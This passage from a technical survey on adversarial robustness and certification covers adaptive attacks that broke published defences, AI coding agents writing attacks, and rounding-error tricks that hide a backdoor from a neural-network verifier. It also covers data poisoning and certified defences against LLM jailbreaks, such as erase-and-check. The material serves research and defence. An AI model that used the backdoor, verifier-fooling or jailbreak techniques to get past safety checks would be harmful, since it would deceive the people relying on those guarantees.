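- Auto-PGD with the usual loss.
- Auto-PGD with a form of DLR that tries to raise one chosen rival class. The attack tries nine rivals in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, again for nine rivals.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image, checks the scores and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 tries.

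An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using several attacks helps because any one of them can fail badly. One defended network kept 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the usual loss but fell to 0% with the DLR loss. On another network, FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.44%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers and found lower accuracy than published for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. On the one network where accuracy was not lower, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a test that restarted PGD 180 times and needed much more computation.

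Adversarially trained networks usually lost much less robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. A 2019 network from Carmon and colleagues, who added unlabelled photographs to the training data, fell from 62.5% to 59.53%.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

AutoAttack runs the same attacks regardless of how a defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) instead designed a separate attack for each of 13 defences from leading conferences. Almost all the defenders had already tried adaptive attacks, which was rare in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13 without new techniques, and found that most of the defences added no robustness.

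The k-Winners Take All defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss nearby. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16%, from the 50.0% its developers had reported. AutoAttack had also shown that the defence was weak, but it left a similar network with 18.50% accuracy, so a standard attack can still overestimate robustness considerably.

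A detector called The Odds are Odd adds noise to an image and rejects it if the scores change in an unusual way. It caught adversarial examples from PGD because the network was abnormally confident about them, and those from the Carlini-Wagner attack because they lay so close to a class boundary that noise often changed the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues instead created adversarial examples whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, with and without added noise. The detection rate fell from a reported 71.4% to zero.

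The hardest case was a defence with a separate adversarially trained detector for each class, which Tramèr and colleagues had expected to withstand attack. An attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class the classifier predicts, but the defenders' own attack had tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, which wasted much of the permitted perturbation. Targeting one class at a time reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another.

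Several defenders had made a similar mistake by using attacks that maximised a quantity that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success. Even finding the maximum might not have produced an adversarial example.

Adding a defence to adversarial training sometimes made the network weaker, as happened with thermometer encoding in 2018. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. When it was combined with adversarial training, its accuracy fell from 50% to 32% under a better attack. The same architecture keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone. The combination was probably weaker because the attack used during training was too weak.

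### From 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

Adversarially trained networks improved mainly because researchers gave them more data. In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained on 50 million images from a diffusion model, and Peng and colleagues then improved the architecture slightly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out how to balance network size against the amount of data. *MeanSparse* (2024) modified a network that had already been trained. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate.

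| Network | Main change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues (2017) | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Carmon's group (2019) | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Wang's group (2023) | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Peng's group (2023) | Modified architecture | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | Better balance of size and data | 93.68% | 73.71% |
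| *MeanSparse* (2024) | Filter added after training | 93.60% | 75.28%, later 73.10% |
| Wu and colleagues (2025) | Vision transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of generated images directly. A smaller version of their transformer, trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. When generated images made up nine tenths of the training data, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%.

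The RobustBench leaderboard lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has reached. The figures are identical for both 2023 networks in the table. Carmon's network was still listed at 59.53% in 2026, six years after Croce and Hein measured it.

The accuracy under attack first reported for *MeanSparse* was too high. The method adds a filter before each activation function that replaces any value close to its training-set average with that average. With an average of 1.0 and a threshold of 0.1, for example, 1.06 becomes 1.0 but 1.3 is unchanged. This removes small changes that an attacker might exploit, but it also makes the filter's gradient zero near the average. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the filter to compute the gradient lowered accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues'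 network of the same architecture reaches without the filter.

The same happened on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. According to RobustBench, the filter raised a network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78%, but the better attack brought it down to 42.25%. The filter's apparent gain in robustness therefore seems to have come from gradient masking.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July survey of the RobustBench leaderboard, uses only AutoAttack figures and still ranks *MeanSparse* as the most robust CIFAR-10 network. RobustBench itself ranks the network second. At the time of the survey, the leaderboard had no models from after 2024, so it did not include Wu and colleagues' transformer. The transformer's 74.97% is the highest figure in the table that a later attack has not lowered, though researchers have had less time to attack it.

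### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate an ordinary network would be. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard with the best ordinary classifier, which is 99.50% accurate. The robust networks were less accurate by 12.01 points on average, and the ten most robust by 5.85 points. Wu and colleagues' transformer is 3.74 points less accurate than the same classifier.

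Part of this gap exists because the best ordinary classifier has a better architecture. Robust networks scored 7.59 points lower on average than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. This comparison probably understates the loss for the leading robust networks, because they trained on millions of generated images and the ordinary networks did not. The loss is larger on harder datasets, at 17.47 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet, even though the ℓ∞ radius on ImageNet is only 4/255.

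Adversarial training is also slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the robustness gained from adversarial training does not transfer to other threat models.

### Scaling laws and the human limit

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data could close the remaining gap. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the formula

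loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E is the loss that would remain however large they became. B and E depend on how realistic the generated images are, so the formula can also predict results for perfectly realistic ones.

The formula suggested that Wang's group had used too large a network for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of the size and reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher.

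The long-term forecast was that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors. Their best network had used a little over 10²¹ operations, nearly a billion times fewer.

To find out why accuracy might level off, they examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked images. Assuming people would classify all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The attack had made some images look convincingly like another class. For example, a tampered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse.

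The study is too small to fix a human limit precisely. The three people also misclassified more than a tenth of the same images before any change, so the attack did not cause all their errors. Bartoldson and colleagues used a stricter test for images that no longer matched their labels, counting an image as invalid unless one person recognised it with high confidence or at least two of the four classifiers got it right. By this test, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. Without them, their network's accuracy was 79.49%.

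Invalid images are also a problem for certificates. A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball, so if the correct label changes within the ball, the prediction must be wrong somewhere in it. A perfect score at radius 8/255 is therefore not a sensible goal.

The forecast was based on a single family of convolutional networks. Wu and colleagues' transformer has since beaten the best of them by 1.26 points, with 50 million generated training images instead of 300 million. Better architectures can therefore reduce the data needed, as Bartoldson and colleagues had hoped, but accuracy is still about 15 points below the predicted plateau.

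### AI agents that attack defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could write them. It collected 51 implementations of image defences from research code and 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. An agent received a defence's code, 1,000 images and a maximum perturbation size, and had to write a program that produced adversarial examples. The agent succeeded if the defended model's accuracy on these examples was less than half its accuracy on clean images.

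General-purpose coding agents broke none of the 51 research defences. Carlini and colleagues then built a four-stage agent. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, carried out a useful one-step attack on 13 and broke 11 with a many-step attack.

Many of the failures had little to do with robustness. No model broke any of the sixteen defences that used an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Without those defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the remaining 35, or 31%. But when a defence ran properly and had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right way around them. Tramèr and colleagues had considered this part of the work impossible to automate.

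The table combines these results with those in the final version of the paper, which Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025.

| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The models in the table are much weaker than those of late 2026, so current agents could probably break more than 37% of the research defences. Agents have also begun to invent attack algorithms, and the ones they devised in *Claudini* (2026) outperformed more than 30 existing methods in tests on language models.

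## Attacks on the certificates themselves, 2019 to 2026

A certificate depends on three assumptions: the computer calculates the function in the proof, the attacker stays inside the ball, and the image's correct label is the same throughout the ball. If any of these is false, a defence can fail even though its theorem is correct. Researchers have violated all three assumptions. They have also used certificates to guide attacks and tampered with training data to shrink certified radii.

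### Rounding errors in verifiers

Proofs use real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits, about seven significant digits for a 32-bit floating-point number, and round after nearly every operation. The scores of a running network therefore differ slightly from those in the proof, and the verifier's calculations also contain rounding errors.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these errors into an attack on MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier that Tjeng and colleagues had built:

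1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just certifies it. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would lose the certificate.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the ball where the correct class has its smallest lead.
3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 to small patches of that image, and keep those that reduce the lead.

A certificate is false if the running network misclassifies an input that the certificate covers. Jia and Rinard searched for such inputs using 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and five implementations of convolution in PyTorch, a widely used software library. They found them in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

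The darkened images had been chosen to lie at the limit of what the verifier could certify. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unmodified MNIST images instead. They altered each image in tiny steps until the network's prediction changed, measured the total change, and ran a verifier with that distance as the radius. A sound verifier can never certify that radius, because the altered image lies within it. A mixed-integer verifier certified it for 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.83%) on an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden neurons. β-CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, certified it for 53 of 2,078 images (2.6%) on a network with one hidden neuron.

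These counterexamples lie almost exactly at the certified radius, and some may lie just outside it, because the measured size of the change is rounded. In tests on linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, the highest attack success rate was 23.24% using the rounded size, but 0.16% using a strict upper bound on the size. Jin and colleagues did not apply the strict test to neural networks. For ordinary networks, then, an attacker gains little from the known errors beyond what a very slightly larger change would achieve.

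Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not make the certificates sound, because the error can be much larger than the margin. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier, with inputs in the billions, whose computed radius was wrong by about 1,000.

### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Someone who designs the network can make the rounding error as harmful as they like. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, relied on the order of addition. In 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁷ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁷. As a result,

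10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1 = 1, but 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ = 0.

"Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier" (Zombori et al., 2021) describes a neuron that adds a very large number, its negative and 1. The running network adds the 1 last, so the neuron can switch on. The solvers inside MIPVerify lose the 1 to rounding, so in the verifier's calculation the neuron is always off.

Zombori and colleagues used the neuron to add a backdoor to Wong and Kolter's certified MNIST network. The top-left pixel is black in every MNIST test image. If an attacker raises it above 0.05, the network's answer moves up by one digit, so a 3 becomes a 4. At radius 0.1, MIPVerify reported the same error as for the original network, 4.38%, although the true error was 100%.

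A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to notice, but the designer can replace it with smaller weights spread over many layers. Over 50 layers, weights of about 2.1 multiply to about 2⁵⁴, which is large enough to cause the error. Switches disguised this way fooled MIPVerify in nearly every test.

The proposed defence changes each weight at random by up to a billionth of its value. The original network's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, but the two huge weights no longer cancelled each other out. The change disables the backdoor in about half of cases. In one test where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of test images. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

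Looser bounds offer some accidental protection. CROWN certified 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds left more room for error. However, Jia and Rinard also fooled CROWN with a network they built for the purpose, in which one class's score led by only 10⁻⁷. Multiplying the scores by 10⁷ would make them look normal.

### Rounding in randomised smoothing

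The smoothing theorem relies on an overlap between nearby images, in that most noisy copies of one could also have come from the other. Voráček and Hein (2022) showed in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that rounding can destroy this overlap, because adding noise to a stored number leaves traces of that number in the last digits of the result.

Their simplest classifier takes one number x, subtracts 210/255 and adds it back. It answers 1 if the result is exactly x and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it would always answer 1. On a computer, numbers made by adding noise to 210/255 pass, but many others lose their last digits to rounding and fail. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the usual procedure certified the answer 1 within a radius of 1.26 around 210/255. Yet at 0, only 0.82 away, 46% of the copies gave 1, so the smoothed answer there is 0.

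Voráček and Hein applied the same test to every pixel of stored CIFAR-10 images, with the ten classes merged into two. The resulting classifier had a certified accuracy of 100% on 1,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 3, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass an official test on known images and use an ordinary network for all other inputs.

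The repair rounds each noisy pixel to a whole brightness level and draws the rounded values directly, using random integers and precisely computed probabilities. For the one-number classifier, the certified radius falls to 0.6, so the certified range no longer reaches 0. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds with the repair and 9.82 without it. In the main comparison on an ordinary network, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, so earlier smoothing results are probably close to correct.

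Jin and colleagues reported rounding attacks on smoothed MNIST classifiers with success rates of up to 21.11%. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce these results. They point out that the attack tried many candidates and accepted a simple majority vote as proof of a changed prediction, so some successes may have been due to chance in the sampling.

Networks with a Lipschitz constant of one are less exposed, because rounding adds an error of about 10⁻⁸ in each layer and later layers cannot magnify it much.

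### Making verifiers sound

The usual fix is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. When Jin and colleagues computed certified radii this way for random linear classifiers, the success rate of their attack fell from about 50% to zero.

Even these limits can fail if the deployed network adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. Processors and graphics cards may use different orders. A presentation by Continental (2026), a car-parts maker, gives the example of adding 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. A verifier that starts with 1 + 1 gets 2⁵³ + 2 for both limits, but a computer that starts with 2⁵³ + 1 gets 2⁵³, which lies outside them. Precision also matters. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, so a network that computes it can behave differently at each precision. Continental describes two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP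 and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for different orders of addition.

Jia and Rinard discuss two alternatives. Exact arithmetic would remove rounding from the verifier, but it is probably too slow, and the deployed network would have to use it too. A network whose weights and activations are all multiples of fixed step sizes avoids the problem, because the computer can round each result back to its exact value. Researchers have done much less work on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

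Verifiers can also contain programming errors. SoundnessBench, a benchmark from 2024, tests for these with networks trained to have known counterexamples that attacks rarely find. A verifier that reports a proof of robustness where a counterexample is known has a bug, and the benchmark exposed bugs in several leading tools.

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025), Tobler, Syeda and Murray went further and wrote a Lipschitz-based certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about programs. Among other problems, they addressed GloRo's use of power iteration to estimate how far a layer can stretch distances. The estimates approach the true value from below. For a layer that stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1, a search that starts halfway between the two directions gives 1.58, then 1.96 after one step. Both are below the true value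 of 2, which makes the certified radius too large.

### Valid certificates for the wrong class

Even with perfect arithmetic, a certificate covers only the ball around the image that the system receives. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein exploited this in *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020). Their attack makes changes that look natural but fall outside the usual balls. It penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and strong colour shifts, so the result resembles a shadow or a change in lighting. It also moves the image far enough into the wrong class that the wrong label receives a valid certificate. The attack worked on both smoothed and interval-trained networks.

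Such changes can be very large in the usual norms. Darkening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 leaves the picture easy to recognise, but the ℓ2 size of the change is about 5.5, which is 39 times the usual radius for Lipschitz-based certificates.

The attack shows that a large certified radius is poor evidence that an image is genuine, though it does not contradict any theorem. Ordinary attacks stop just past the boundary between two classes, where certified radii are small. An attacker who moves further past the boundary defeats a defender who tries to recognise adversarial examples by their small radii, a method that Cullen and colleagues call a heuristic without theoretical backing.

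### When the correct label changes inside the ball

A certified ball can also be too large, so that it includes inputs whose correct label is different. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues changed MNIST digits slightly, but enough that people saw a different digit. A certified network provably kept its original answer, which was now wrong.

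Arithmetic shows why this happens at large ℓ∞ radii. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every MNIST image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can be both accurate and robust. At 0.4, the attacker can dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4, which cuts the contrast from 1 to 0.2. The attacker can also draw new strokes at 0.4, almost as bright as the dimmed originals.

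Standard tests miss these errors because they apply the original label throughout the ball. They therefore count a network as robust even when it ignores a meaningful change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks less sensitive to such changes. The attacked CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid are a similar case.

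### Certificates that guide attackers and poisoned training data

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can help attackers, citing an attack they published in 2024. If an image has a certified radius of 0.3, an attacker can skip every change smaller than that. Certificates for misclassified images also help. Suppose the attacker finds an adversarial example 1.0 away from the original, with a certified radius of 0.4. Every point less than 0.4 from that example gets the same wrong answer, so the attacker can move towards the original and reduce the change to just over 0.6.

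Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This would hinder attackers who can only send inputs and read the answers, but it would not stop the white-box attacker that most research assumes, who can compute the certificates. The attack makes adversarial examples outside the certified ball easier to find, but it cannot succeed inside a valid one.

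An attacker may also tamper with the data before training. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2021), Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues made imperceptible changes to training images and left the labels correct. Smoothed networks trained on these images still produced valid certificates, but the certified radii were smaller for a class that the attacker had chosen. A defender could notice the loss by measuring certified accuracy for each class, but would need a network trained on clean data for comparison.

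### Does a certificate show that an input is safe?

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has already attacked an input. This appears to contradict a 2023 proof by Mangal and colleagues that if a system answers only when it can certify radius ε, none of the inputs it answers are adversarial examples.

Wong and Kolter had proposed this rule for detecting attacks. It works because distance is the same in both directions, so if the attacker moved an image by at most ε, a certificate of radius ε at the altered image also covers the original. Here, "not an adversarial example" means only that the attack did not change the answer, which may already have been wrong.

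The two theorems are compatible. Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker limited to the certified ball cannot change the prediction. Their claim concerns inputs the defender knows nothing about, including images like those of Ghiasi's group, whose originals lie far outside the ball. But a certificate of radius ε rules out every successful attack of size ε or less, whatever the method, so they go too far in saying that the only reliable, actionable information is the absence of a certificate.

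The best LipNeXt network on CIFAR-10 classifies 92.7% of test images correctly and certifies 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. If it answered only certified inputs, it would refuse the 11% of test images that it classifies correctly but cannot certify at that radius. Mangal and colleagues note that an attacker can also cause refusals on purpose. An attack of size 36/255 lowers a Lipschitz-based certified radius by at most 36/255, so an image certified at 72/255 will still be certified at 36/255 after the attack. The network classifies 68.6% of test images correctly with a certified radius of 72/255, and these are guaranteed a correct, certified answer under any attack of size 36/255.

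The remaining disagreement is about whether small balls are worth certifying. Mangal and colleagues defend them as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. They argue that nobody can formally define, in general, when two images look alike, and that if a second network judged similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once. Methods for balls also extend to some other changes, such as rotations, where the limit is on the angle instead of the size of each pixel change.

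These are good reasons to certify small balls, but Cullen and colleagues worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. They present this as likely but do not measure it.

Using certified accuracy as a lower bound also assumes that the correct label never changes within ε of a natural image. Mangal and colleagues state this assumption and cite evidence that images of different classes in standard datasets are far apart. But that evidence covers only images in the datasets, and an attacker can draw a new digit. The assumption is plausible at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, where most changes are barely visible, but it fails for some MNIST digits at the large ℓ∞ radii that researchers have certified.

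## Certificates for transformers and language models

Most of the certified networks described so far classify images without using attention. The largest AI systems are transformers, which use attention, and many of them work with text. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, a problem LipNeXt avoided by moving information between pixels with shifts instead. For text, a norm ball is also a poor description of what an attacker can do to a sentence.

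### Why dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words, parts of words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them. If each token is a single number and the other learned weights are left out, the output for token i is

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(a · xᵢ · xⱼ),

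where a is a learned number and the weights Pᵢⱼ add up to one.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that no finite constant covers this layer. Suppose xᵢ is zero. Every product xᵢ · xⱼ is then zero too, so all N tokens get the same weight. At that point, the slope of fᵢ as xᵢ changes is

1/N + a · (variance of the tokens),

and the variance has no upper limit.

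For example, if a = 1 and three tokens have the values 0, 100 and −100, the first output is their average, 0. If the first token rises to 0.01, the weights become roughly 24%, 67% and 9%, and the output jumps to 57.5. With the other tokens at 1,000 and −1,000, the slope at zero would be a hundred times steeper.

Limiting the inputs to a fixed range gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constant depends on the range. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound grows with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens. Pixels have a fixed range, but later attention layers receive the outputs of earlier layers, whose range also needs a bound.

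### Attention with a bound

Kim and colleagues replaced the product with a distance, so that Pᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)²) when each token is a single number. The tokens at 100 and −100 then have almost no weight, and moving the first token by 0.01 moves its output by about 0.01. Distant tokens have little effect on the average because their weight falls much faster than their distance grows.

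In the full version, attention compares two learned transformations of each token, the query and the key. The bound holds only if both use the same weights, which lowers performance according to *LipsFormer* (2023). The bound still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as log N in the ℓ∞ norm and √N · log N in the ℓ2 norm.

LipsFormer, a vision transformer, compares only the directions of the query and key vectors. It adds a small constant to avoid dividing by a length close to zero. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) points out that the official code may set this constant to zero, which could leave the layer without a bound.

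Newhouse and colleagues kept the dot product but divided it by the vectors' dimension d instead of the usual √d. They measure a vector by the root mean square of its entries, and a whole text by its largest token. In this norm, the attention operation has a Lipschitz constant of at most

max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where q and k are the queries and keys and v contains the values that the layer averages. If none of these norms exceeds one, neither does the constant.

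### Transformers with enforced bounds

To keep the vectors small, Newhouse and colleagues checked the weight matrices after every training step and reduced any that could stretch its input by more than a chosen cap. They also removed layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a transformer and has no useful Lipschitz bound.

A transformer with two million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare text, where accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. Newhouse and colleagues then trained versions with 145 million parameters on text from the internet.

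| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 0.7 billion |
| Cap of 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| Cap of 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| Cap of 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |

With a cap of 16, the two matrices in a block without attention can together stretch distances by a factor of about 227. Larger vectors also weaken the bound on attention, and these effects compound from layer to layer. The version that matched the baseline therefore has a bound of 10²⁶⁴. It also needed four times as much training text.

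Dividing a score margin of 10 by 10²⁶⁴ gives a certified radius of at most about 10⁻²⁶³, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The bound is therefore useless for certification, though like most product bounds it is probably far above the true constant. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. With neither caps nor normalisation, the same design failed to train.

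The bound of 10 certifies small changes to the vectors that represent tokens, but someone who edits text replaces whole tokens. Two unrelated token vectors of the maximum size are about 1.4 apart, so under the bound a swap could change the scores by up to about 14 in root mean square. The model's settings already keep the scores below about 8 by this measure, which limits any change to about 16, so the bound adds almost nothing when whole tokens are replaced.

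Newhouse and colleagues compared two small CIFAR-10 networks under adversarial attack. Both had clean accuracy of about 45%, but their Lipschitz bounds were 15.2 and 7,618.8. The network with the smaller bound stayed more accurate as the attacks grew larger.

### What counts as a small change to a text

Unlike a pixel, a word cannot be changed by a small amount, only replaced with another word. Mangal and colleagues, who defend the use of norm balls for images, acknowledge that some gibberish strings do not fit into a ball around a text. Attackers who want a chatbot to answer a harmful request also don't need to hide their changes. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) that the text attackers add can be longer than the request.

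Certificates for text usually limit which words may change, or how many. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses edit distance, the smallest number of deletions, insertions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Even one edit can change the correct label, as when someone inserts "not" into "the film was good". The problem that arose for MNIST digits at large radii can therefore arise for text at a radius of one edit.

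A narrower threat model lets the attacker replace words only with synonyms from a fixed list. In 2019 Huang's group applied interval bound propagation to these substitutions. For each word, the method finds the smallest box that contains the vectors for the word and its synonyms, then passes the boxes through the network. If ten words in a review have four synonyms each, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible texts, and a single pass covers them all. The boxes also contain points that correspond to no word, which loosens the bound. Kumar and colleagues point out that synonym certificates do not cover attacks that add text.

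### Deleting tokens at random

A text classifier can be smoothed by having it vote over copies of the text with random words deleted, since adding Gaussian noise to a word makes no sense. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced this form of smoothing, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extended it to text classification with more than two classes. *AdaptDel* lets the deletion rate vary.

Suppose a classifier votes on random copies of a text, each made by deleting every token independently with probability p, and the correct class gets a share pA of the votes on the original text. If an attacker inserts r tokens, a copy loses all of them with probability p^r, and what remains has the same distribution as a copy of the original text. The correct class therefore gets at least p^r · pA of the votes. With p = 0.9 and pA = 0.95, it keeps a majority after up to six insertions.

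A substitution combines a deletion and an insertion, so the guarantee against substitutions is slightly weaker. The correct class keeps at least p^r − (1 − pA) of the votes, which is enough to certify five substitutions in the example. A high deletion rate gives stronger guarantees but requires a classifier that can label a text correctly from a tenth of its words.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to Llama-3, an open-weight language model. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model answer a request it should refuse. The method makes copies of the prompt, removing random tokens from the user's part of each copy and leaving the fixed instructions intact. If each copy keeps 20 of the user's 100 tokens, about 51% of the copies contain none of three altered tokens.

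Cheng and colleagues also trained the model to cope with missing tokens. The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts. These are results against particular attacks, so they are not certified accuracies.

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an adversarial suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the resulting formula. If each altered copy resists the attack with probability α, the chance that at least half of N copies resist is

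Σ (N choose t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N.

With α = 0.8 and ten copies, this is 99.4%. But *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the assumption rarely holds, because attack success declines gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a failure probability estimated from known attacks. Both guarantees depend on how the attack behaves, and an attacker can look for a suffix that behaves differently.

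### Erase-and-check

Defences for language models that come without proofs have repeatedly failed against adaptive attacks. Kumar and colleagues therefore designed erase-and-check, which guarantees that adding a limited number of tokens cannot disguise a harmful prompt from a safety filter. The filter is a separate model that labels text as harmful or safe. For text added at the end, the procedure is:

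1. Choose d, the largest number of added tokens to defend against.
2. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
3. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to d.
4. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful prompt P, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is P itself. So if the filter flags P, erase-and-check also flags the attacked prompt, whatever the added tokens are.

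The certified accuracy on harmful prompts equals the filter's accuracy on the original prompts, so it can be measured without running an attack. With Llama 2 as the filter, it was 92% on 520 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues had trained for the task, reached 100% on 120 test prompts. Without erasing, an attack that added 12 tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

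The guarantee does not weaken as d grows, but the number of checks increases. If the attacker inserts one block of text anywhere, the procedure must try erasing every block of up to d tokens. If the attacker can scatter the added tokens, it must try erasing every subset of up to d tokens. The table gives the number of filter runs for a 40-token input, including the run on the whole prompt.

| Largest number of erased tokens, d | Added at the end | One block anywhere | Scattered tokens |
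|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 80 | 821 |
| 4 | 5 | 155 | 102,091 |
| 6 | 7 | 226 | 4,598,479 |
| 20 | 21 | 611 | about 620 billion |

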